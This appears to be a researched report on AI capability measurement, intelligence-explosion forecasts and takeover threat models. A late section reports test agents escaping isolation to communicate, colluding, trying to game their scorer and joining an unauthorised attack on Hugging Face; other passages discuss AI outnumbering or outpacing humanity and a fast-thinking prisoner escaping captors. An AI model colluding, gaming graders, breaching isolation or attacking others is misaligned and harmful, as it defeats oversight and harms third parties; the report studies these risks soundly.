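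GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. That difference is small, and a model with a 3% chance on every problem would still score zero about 13% of the time. The repeat attempts make the evidence for a real difference much stronger, because Astra solved the same two problems in ten attempts out of ten, at no more than $271 each. If the other four models had even a 50% chance on each of those two problems, all eight of their attempts would fail only 0.4% of the time.

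Sol also had longer to think, since $300 bought roughly twice as many tokens for Sol as for Astra, whose tokens cost about twice as much. Astra, the better model, won on these two problems with less text, so the amount of search can't easily explain its wins.

Epoch AI then spent more on Astra, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists the successes:

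| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside dense networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
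| 571 | How dense a network can be without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 cost of the official run, and solved two and a half times as many problems. Of the 63 problems that Astra never solved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, or 172 attempts in all.

Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300. On this evidence, longer attempts mattered more than repeated short ones. The same pattern held on a smaller scale for Problem 126, where the cheapest proof cost $154. A $150 cap would have stopped all four successful attempts, so a single $300 attempt would have been a better use of the money than two $150 attempts.

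Small budgets did better on Problem 74, where two of the six disproofs cost less than $100. If each attempt capped at $100 has a one in three chance of success, three attempts have about a 70% chance of producing at least one disproof. All six longer attempts succeeded, but the slowest took 19 hours, while three capped attempts run in parallel could finish in about six. Someone in a hurry might accept the lower chance. The samples are very small, and Astra could see its remaining budget, so it would probably have worked differently with a $100 cap.

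Budgets also affected the official score by accident. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used Sol's prices to calculate Astra's spending, and attempts that ran to the limit actually cost between $545 and $572. Astra disproved problem 1 during this run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that success because it exceeded the intended limit. With a limit of about $550, the same run would have scored three.

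Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two groups of them have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on work, and the largest of them is half of 2^n. Mathematicians had got the largest number down to about 22% of 2^n, and Erdős believed it could not go below some fixed percentage above zero. Astra found that the percentage can be made as small as one likes if n is large enough. It took 27 hours in one attempt and 84 in the other.

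A problem that stood for 95 years and was then solved in 27 hours may still have been within human reach. Nobody knows how many hours people had put into it, and Bloom warns that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed. The disproof of problem 74, for instance, seems to use only elementary arguments. The test could equally understate the models' ability, because a correct proof still has to be written in Lean. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

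By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone. Many of the new solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI didn't obtain these proofs under Epoch AI's fixed budget, so the rise from 5 to 17 can't be divided between better models and more computation.

An experiment by the non-profit First Proof comes closer to separating the two. Humans had already solved its ten research problems, in solutions of at most 12 pages that had not been public, and experts graded ordinary written proofs. First Proof (2026) reports that in October 2026 Astra on its own solved seven of the ten for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's open model, solved none, at a cost of about $2,000.

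So Astra solved two more problems with 52 times the money, but a weaker model with a similar budget solved far fewer. In the previous round, ProofCouncil had solved seven of ten problems for $3,200. This time, a newer model matched that score for about a ninetieth of the price. That ratio is very rough, because the problems were different and each round had only ten. It also leaves out the cost of training the newer model.

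### Measuring difficulty in human hours

Scores on mathematics problems say little about how large a piece of ordinary work an AI can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this with a time horizon. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them. The tasks ranged from a few seconds to many hours. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

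chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance of success is 50%, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. With β = 1 and a horizon of one hour, a model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, was close to this example, and horizons have become much longer since then.

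The formula doesn't include the AI's working time, so a model that does a one-hour task in two minutes gets the same horizon as one that takes two days. Human time serves only as a measure of difficulty, on the reasonable assumption that longer tasks contain more steps that can go wrong. A horizon of eight hours therefore doesn't mean that the AI works for eight hours or can run unattended for that long. To find a speed-up factor, we would have to divide the human's time by the AI's on tasks that both complete. An AI that needs 12 minutes for a two-hour task has a speed-up factor of ten on that task, whatever its horizon.

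Any of the three ways of using more computation can lengthen a model's horizon. The model may make fewer mistakes per step, reason for longer, or notice a failed attempt and start again. The horizon is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on which of these happened, but for the same reason it can't be used to distinguish speed from quality.

The horizon also depends on which tasks and people are chosen. If the tasks included multiplying thousand-digit numbers, which people would have to do by hand, any computer would have a horizon of many days. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers to fix some faults in its software. The same AI would have a much shorter horizon if the tasks were timed with the maintainers instead of the contractors. Open problems don't fit on the scale. Nobody can say how many hours problem 1 takes a person, since no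 person had finished it.

### The same number of hours for people and machines

Another METR study, *RE-Bench* (2024) by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues, timed both humans and AI agents on seven tasks in AI research engineering, such as making code run faster or training a better small model with limited resources. On each task, the starting solution scored 0 and a strong reference solution scored 1. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and AI agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview worked on the same tasks with the same computers.

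With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored about twice as high as the agents at 32 hours. For the 32-hour scores, the researchers took the best result from several shorter attempts, for both experts and agents.

The agents proposed and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which explains their early lead. In two hours, a person can do little more than read the code and run a first experiment. After that, the agents mostly kept trying variations of the same ideas, while the experts learned from their results and changed direction. One clear exception was an agent's graphics-chip code, which ran faster than any expert's. These models are now two years old, so the hour at which people overtook them is no guide to current systems, but the pattern still usefully illustrates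 high speed combined with weaker judgement.

PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, later found the same pattern over a longer period. AI agents had to reproduce the results of recent machine-learning papers from scratch. Researchers who had or were working towards doctorates in the field attempted the same task on three of the papers. OpenAI's o1 was ahead at first, but the humans overtook it after about 24 hours. After 48 hours, their best attempts averaged 41%, against 27% for o1.

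It is also fair to compare people and agents on equal budgets instead of equal hours. Astra's first disproof of problem 1 took 27 hours and cost $405, or $15 an hour, far less than a mathematician's pay. With equal budgets, the operator could run many agents for each person. That would help a great deal on tasks where someone can check the results, and much less on tasks where the agents all get stuck at the same point.

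## Forecasts of AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems already help people build better AI systems, which can then help more. How much this loop will speed up progress depends on what improves each round. AI systems that do research could become faster, more numerous or better at it, and forecasts differ partly because forecasters assume different mixtures of the three.

### The speed loop

The simplest forecast uses only speed. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a mailing list about future technology, began with the rule of thumb that computer power doubles every two years. Suppose that AIs of human ability take over the research behind this trend and always run on the newest machines. Each doubling still takes them two years of their own time. The first therefore takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year,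 the third six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In Yudkowsky's scenario, computer power has doubled infinitely many times by the end of the fourth year. He concluded that such machines could keep up with any task, no matter how quickly it got harder, without becoming any smarter.

The idea came from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but his version relied more on numbers than on speed. He imagined a steady budget for buying artificial computer scientists, who would work alongside the human ones. Let c be the size of the whole community, with the human part counted as 1, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending. Then

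dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

In the first equation, the community adds scientists as fast as the budget allows. In the second, prices fall faster as the community grows, and the constant a is set so that they halve every four years when c, the community's capacity, is 1. Solomonoff guessed that a machine with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost about $10,000 forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from that later date would make c infinite after 11.1 years. With a tenth of that budget, it would take 21.5 years, because falling prices cause most of the growth. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he still expected the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

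The economist Robin Hanson replied within a day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why a doubling should keep taking two years of the researchers' own time (Hanson 1996). Another member of the list replied that speed alone is enough once computers are as intelligent as people. This is a fair reply to Hanson's first point, but it doesn't address the second. Leitl (1996) added the practical objection that the rate at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising. Fast designers would also have to wait for someone to make the chips.

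It's easy to see what such waiting does to the loop. Suppose that no round can take less than three months.

| Computer power | Time needed with no minimum | Time needed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 16 times | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 32 times | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| 1,024 times | 1.4 days less than 4 years | 5.25 years |
| About 1 million times | 2 minutes less than 4 years | 7.75 years |

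The minimum has no effect until the fifth round. After that, computer power doubles every three months instead of racing towards infinity, which is still a sixteenfold increase every year.

### An equation for research

In the same exchange, Hanson suggested that improvements might get harder so quickly that smarter machines would take longer to find the next one. Economists have an equation that includes this possibility. Ord traces it to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

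Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and Ȧ the rate at which it grows. L is the number of researchers and δ the productivity of each. λ is again the stepping-on-toes exponent, which accounts for duplicated work. β, which is above zero, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If the number of researchers stays the same, A grows more slowly than an exponential. In Jones's paper, the population also grows, which avoids this slowdown.

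AI offers another way to avoid it, because better software amounts to more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. AI labour is then L = CA. If AIs do all the research, the equation becomes

Ȧ = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if λ > β and slows down if λ < β. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the exponent on A is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% more time than the last.

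| | Time to 1,000 times the efficiency | Time to 1 million times |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.4 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| β = 0.6 | 10 years | 20 years |
| β = 0.8 | 20 years | 101 years |

In the first row, A would become infinite after 7.7 years. Nobody has measured λ or β well enough to say which row is right. Solomonoff suspected that λ could be above 1 for machines, because the parts of one large machine can share every detail of their thinking, while human colleagues have to talk to share their ideas.

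Ord points out that these equations describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. The AI researchers at the end are no better at research than those at the start, but the same hardware does the work of many more researchers. In Bostrom's terms, the outcome is speed or collective superintelligence. Ord treats the model as a kind of lower bound, because the AIs could also do research that makes them more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably combines this with research that gets more work from the same hardware.

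The model also treats speed and number as the same thing. If software becomes twice as efficient, an operator can run twice as many researchers or make each one think twice as fast. Unlike faster thinking, adding researchers makes them get in one another's way more. If all the gains went into speed, and nothing else held the researchers up, their output would grow in proportion to A instead of A^λ. The exponent would then be 2 − β, which is 1.6 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so progress would accelerate in both. Having nothing else hold them up is a demanding condition, because their experiments would have to speed up as much as their thinking.

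### How long each round takes

In the equation, every improvement takes effect immediately, but a better training method helps only after someone has trained a model with it. Ord calls the length of one round of improvement the generation time, and his main result is that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

Suppose that an AI's ability starts at 2 and that each six-month round squares it. After three years it has reached about 18 billion billion, but it is still finite, as it will be after any number of rounds. To become infinite by a certain date, ability has to go through infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds must shrink quickly enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total. They shrink too slowly if round n takes 2/n years, because the first ten rounds take 5.9 years, the first hundred take 10.4, and the total has no limit. If round n takes 2/n² years,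 all the rounds together take about 3.3 years.

The gain from each round hardly matters by comparison. Adding the same small amount each time is enough, as long as ability keeps growing without limit. Ord proves that infinite growth requires both conditions.

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, but the result is useful because it shows what would stop the acceleration. Some rounds of improvement take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Improving the main training run takes months. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but Ord expects such changes to soon stop producing gains if the model itself stays the same. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time of the whole process close to zero.

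If generation time has a minimum, and each round improves ability by a fixed percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential. Ord therefore suggests that an intelligence explosion might have several phases. Progress would speed up while AIs took over the work and shortened the rounds, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off as ability approached some limit. It would be hard to tell from the early phase how far the process would go. For example, a measure of ability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be speeding up, but it would never become infinite, even if this pattern continued forever.

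Steady growth could still be very fast. If AI made research ten times faster and then never sped it up further, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Coding and research taste

Efficiency may not be enough to automate all of AI research. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI good at tasks where nobody can reliably score the results. Choosing what to investigate is one of these tasks. A test can show whether code runs, but it may take months to find out whether an experiment was worth doing.

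The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, models coding separately from research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. In its model, AIs automate coding before research taste.

Quality enters these forecasts mainly through research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments. Taste is valuable because it makes better use of whatever is scarce. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and two of them usually lead to an improvement. If the chips are already busy, an AI that prepares each experiment in an hour instead of a week makes little difference. A researcher with better taste might choose experiments of which six in 100 succeed, which would triple the company's progress with the same chips.

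In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They used to predict its arrival from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. They now prefer to estimate the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, subtract one, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI would later work 2 times as fast, then 3 times, then 5 times.

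The project's next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would choose to have AI researchers and no humans over the world's best human researchers and no AI. Reaching it requires research taste as well as coding skill.

### Would computing power hold them back?

AI researchers need chips for their experiments, so if chips are the bottleneck, a million brilliant researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results, as Amdahl's law suggests. Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland proposed a way to think about this in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025).

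One thought experiment compares an ordinary AI company with an imaginary slow one that has the same total amount of computing. The slow company has only a week to do its research instead of a year, and its staff are fewer and less talented. Most people would expect it to achieve far less. A fully automated company would have faster, better and more numerous researchers than the ordinary one. If losing so much labour would severely reduce progress, gaining it should be a great advantage. Someone who thinks that computing power is the main limit on progress should expect the slow company to do almost as well as the ordinary one.

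The argument is useful, but it assumes that losses and gains are roughly symmetrical. We can test this with the formula that Demirer and colleagues used for software, where σ measures how well one input can make up for a lack of another. We give research labour and computing power equal weight and change only the amount of labour.

| σ | With 100 times less labour | With 100 times more labour |
|---|---|---|
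| 0.5 | 50 times slower | 2 times faster |
| 1 | 10 times slower | 10 times faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times slower | 30 times faster |

The effects are symmetrical only when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, the slow company does terribly, but the automated company gains very little. A person can therefore believe that the slow company would fail and still think that computing power is a severe bottleneck.

Greenblatt and Lifland consider possible asymmetries. Companies choose how many chips to buy for each researcher, and they have good reason to stop hiring when another researcher would add less than the same money spent on chips. The current balance therefore isn't an accident, which weakens the natural reply that it would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped helping at about the amount that human companies have.

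The available data don't settle the value of σ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could replace computing power fairly easily in their basic model, but not when they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models.

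The two results reflect a disagreement about how AI research works. As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can train more small models. If lessons from small models also hold for large ones, researchers can run a growing number of useful experiments without new hardware. But if researchers have to test ideas at nearly full size, each useful experiment will still take a lot of compute, and may take even more over time. Better research taste would help in either case, but it can't entirely replace a test whose result nobody can predict.

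### Benthall's objection

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned whether an AI could improve itself very far without outside help. He started from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, or "recalcitrance". If effort grows in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out, and growth eventually becomes linear.

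Benthall then looked at prediction, an ability that every intelligent system needs. He modelled a system that starts with expectations about the world, called a prior, and updates them in the statistically correct way when it gets new data. The system could improve its predictions in four ways.

Benthall considered four ways that a system that learns by updating a prior on data could improve itself. It could calculate its updates more accurately until they were perfect, or faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It could change its prior, but without new data it would have no good reason to prefer one prior to another. It could also get better data, but only by interacting with the world. Benthall concluded that a system can't cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own software, and that concern about AI should focus more on who controls data and hardware.

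He is right that these limits exist, but he doesn't show how close present systems are to them. Perfect updating may be as far above today's AI as perfect play is above a chess beginner. His example of growing recalcitrance is also quite pessimistic. It corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 2 in the economists' equation, so ideas get harder to find much faster than in the slow case above.

AI researchers also routinely do something similar to changing a prior. They train several new model designs on the same data and keep the one that predicts new examples best. This doesn't contradict Benthall, since the comparison uses data, but the company may already have that data. In programming and mathematics, a system can produce its own data by attempting problems and checking the answers. Benthall's objection is much stronger for subjects like medicine, where better predictions depend on observations that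 nobody has made yet.

### What companies report

Most figures on AI's role in AI research come from companies that sell AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's products and research software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, and those ratings could be systematically wrong.

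AI can write a large share of the code without making research much faster. Suppose that writing code took a quarter of a researcher's time, and AI now does 80% of it instantly. The researcher's work now takes 0.75 + 0.05, or 80%, of the time it used to, so it is only 1.25 times faster. In September, Anthropic still said it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) provides some independent evidence about whether AI can carry out research alone. The researchers gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

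We would expect this from AIs that are good at coding but lack research taste. But two cases are weak evidence about AI research in general, and the researchers may have judged work on their own questions unusually strictly. A company can also benefit greatly from agents that do the engineering while a person decides what to try.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much more detailed outside assessment, appeared in November. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power and staffing. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

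METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. The models' scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

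The result depends considerably on the analysis method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies gave 1.4. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR suggests that the figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understate their ability, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

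Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks with easily checked answers. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. As with Elo ratings in chess, a different scale could give a different ratio.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because the staff had answered quickly in informal polls. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company as a whole could have sped up much less. By Amdahl's law, making 45% of the work 12 times as fast makes the whole 1.7 times as fast.

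The most serious problem is that outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to determine. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also worry that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access.

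The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic's estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 times in its report on Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in its report on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher mainly because it included newer, unreleased models.

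METR also saw no sign that bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the project and had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic's staff told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

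### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at almost every task. Their methods give a range of dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

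| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in employees' self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's work that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times faster by November 2026 | February 2027 |

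These dates aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the forecasts use METR's estimate, and others use what Anthropic or its employees report about the same models. If those figures are too high, several forecasts will be too early.

The February date needs particular caution because it relies only on the model runs that reach a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Before METR's report, even the version of the model with the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance of that. If the true speed-up is 1.4, these are the wrong runs to use. Lifland and colleagues found that the predicted date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. They are still unsure why their model was wrong.

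Their forecasts have changed direction before. In 2025 the same group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August he still gave the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November the group thought AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the original scenario.

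It is sensible to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, but revisions this large suggest that the next measurements could move the date by another year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that the METR report should shorten people's forecasts, but he thinks some people are overreacting and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Much depends on how good AI's research taste already is. In the typical run that gives the February date, it matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. The two results that the original authors rejected are hard to reconcile with this, although the agents that produced them used older models. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether the newest models choose experiments as well as a professional researcher, so forecasters have to infer research taste from benchmarks, productivity surveys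 and the overall pace of progress. All of these also depend on how fast AIs work and how many of them a company can run.

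## Which kind of advantage would be dangerous, and how

Whether people could stop an AI that had surpassed human researchers and acted against them depends partly on the kind of advantage it had. Some writers argue that large numbers of AIs could defeat humanity, while others point to speed or to better thinking. All of them also need to explain why AIs would turn on people, but that is a separate question, and the arguments below mostly assume a conflict and concern who would win.

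### Human-level minds in great numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could be dangerous because of their numbers. He asked readers to suppose that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason". They don't have to be cleverer than people, as long as each one can do what a person working remotely from a computer could do.

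His estimate of their number compares two costs. He assumed that training the first such system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. With the computing power used for training, the developer could run the system for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Because the copies wouldn't sleep, they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people with ordinary jobs. They could also earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

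The figure depends heavily on how much more computation a model needs for training than for running. For a language model, training takes only about three times as much computation per token as writing, so the computation used for a training run would let the model write about three times as much text as it had read. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens could write 60 trillion, enough to run about 38,000 copies for a year at 50 tokens a second. This understates the workforce, because the copies would write much faster than people type and developers own more hardware than one training run uses. But 38,000 copies would be comparable to a large company and would hardly rival humanity. Karnofsky's population requires far longer training runs or far more hardware.

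The number of copies is also a poor guide to what they could achieve together. If research output grew with the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5), 300 million copies would do the work of about 17,000 researchers who never got in one another's way.

The most doubtful premise is that the AIs would all be on the same side. Karnofsky considered the objection that many companies and governments will have AIs, so no one system could overpower the rest. He replied that this doesn't help if the AIs share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to cooperate, because then the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans is what matters. This is true, but whether the AIs would share goals is the point in dispute. If their goals differ, some of them may defend people against others. Even copies of one model don't automatically have a common goal, since two copies negotiating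 for rival companies have opposite aims despite their identical training.

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about which kind of advantage would be dangerous. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a security test at OpenAI that involved tens of thousands of AI agents, each with its own task and supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model.

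Nobody had given these agents a common goal, but a mistake in the test had made many of their tasks impossible, so those agents all looked for a general way to trick the program that scored them. One agent acted as coordinator and gave hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed parts of the work on. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their chances on their own tasks but would produce information for the group. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their instructions and unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

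The agents worked as a collective, though one far from superintelligent. METR thought the group had reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It also found conflicts and work that may only have distracted the agents from their goal. When the period under investigation ended on 13 July, they still had no general way to trick the scorer.

A shared mistake had held the agents back. Within hours they had found a shortcut to the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round this check. OpenAI had not implemented it, and the shortcut would have worked.

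The incident supports Karnofsky's assumption that AIs can coordinate without anyone telling them to. It is weaker evidence that they would unite against humanity, because cooperating here served each agent's aim of passing a test. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in some settings, which might explain why they helped one another so readily. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a post written in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

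Karnofsky expected warning signs of this kind but was not sure people would act on them in time. He compared the situation to civil wars, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

### A mind that outpaces its captors

The AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates the danger of speed with a film of people slowed down roughly 100 times, who hardly seem to move. Transistors can switch about 10 million times faster than brain cells, so he thinks it possible that digital minds will eventually run 10 million times faster than ours. To them, people would be like plants. They would have 10 million years to make decisions in one of our years, whether a single AI was in charge or a whole economy of them.

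Critch uses this comparison because specific stories about AI disasters often fail to convince people. When people hear such a story, they think of a way to prevent that disaster and conclude that there is no risk, until they hear another story.

The ten-million-fold speed advantage is between components, and whole minds lose much of it. But even a 100-fold advantage would matter. If a government needed a week to agree on a response, an AI running 100 times faster than humans could do nearly two years' worth of preparation in that week.

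A more serious weakness of the comparison with plants is that people can cut down a tree because they also move faster than it does. An AI that thinks 10 million times faster than people but depends on the same lorries and factories doesn't have this physical advantage. And without a specific scenario, nobody can check how many of the steps the AI would need to take consist of thinking.

Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors. Vinge was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Five years of planning by the prisoner would take a little over two and a half minutes of the captors' time. If the plan needed nothing from outside, the captors would have almost no chance to react.

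Most plans need something from the outside world. If an escape required 20 exchanges with a captor who replied once a day, it would take 20 days, however fast the prisoner thought. He could use the time between replies to choose his words extremely well, but the captor would still have 20 days to become suspicious. The prisoner would also need a weakness to exploit. Even with a thousand years to think, he couldn't escape from a cell that had none, although few people would trust themselves to build such a cell.

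Speed is therefore most dangerous where a plan has few slow steps. Cyber operations are the leading example because both the attacker's tools and the target are software. Financial markets also respond within fractions of a second. Persuasion is slower, since people need time to read and reply, although an AI can talk to many of them at once. Building weapons or factories is slower still.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 analysed a piece of software in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, according to Digital Today. A human expert might take about 12 hours, which would make the model about 70 times faster on this one task.

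A longer test involved taking over a whole simulated company network, which required 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, and an average of 22 steps per attempt. A month later, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported a success rate of six in ten.

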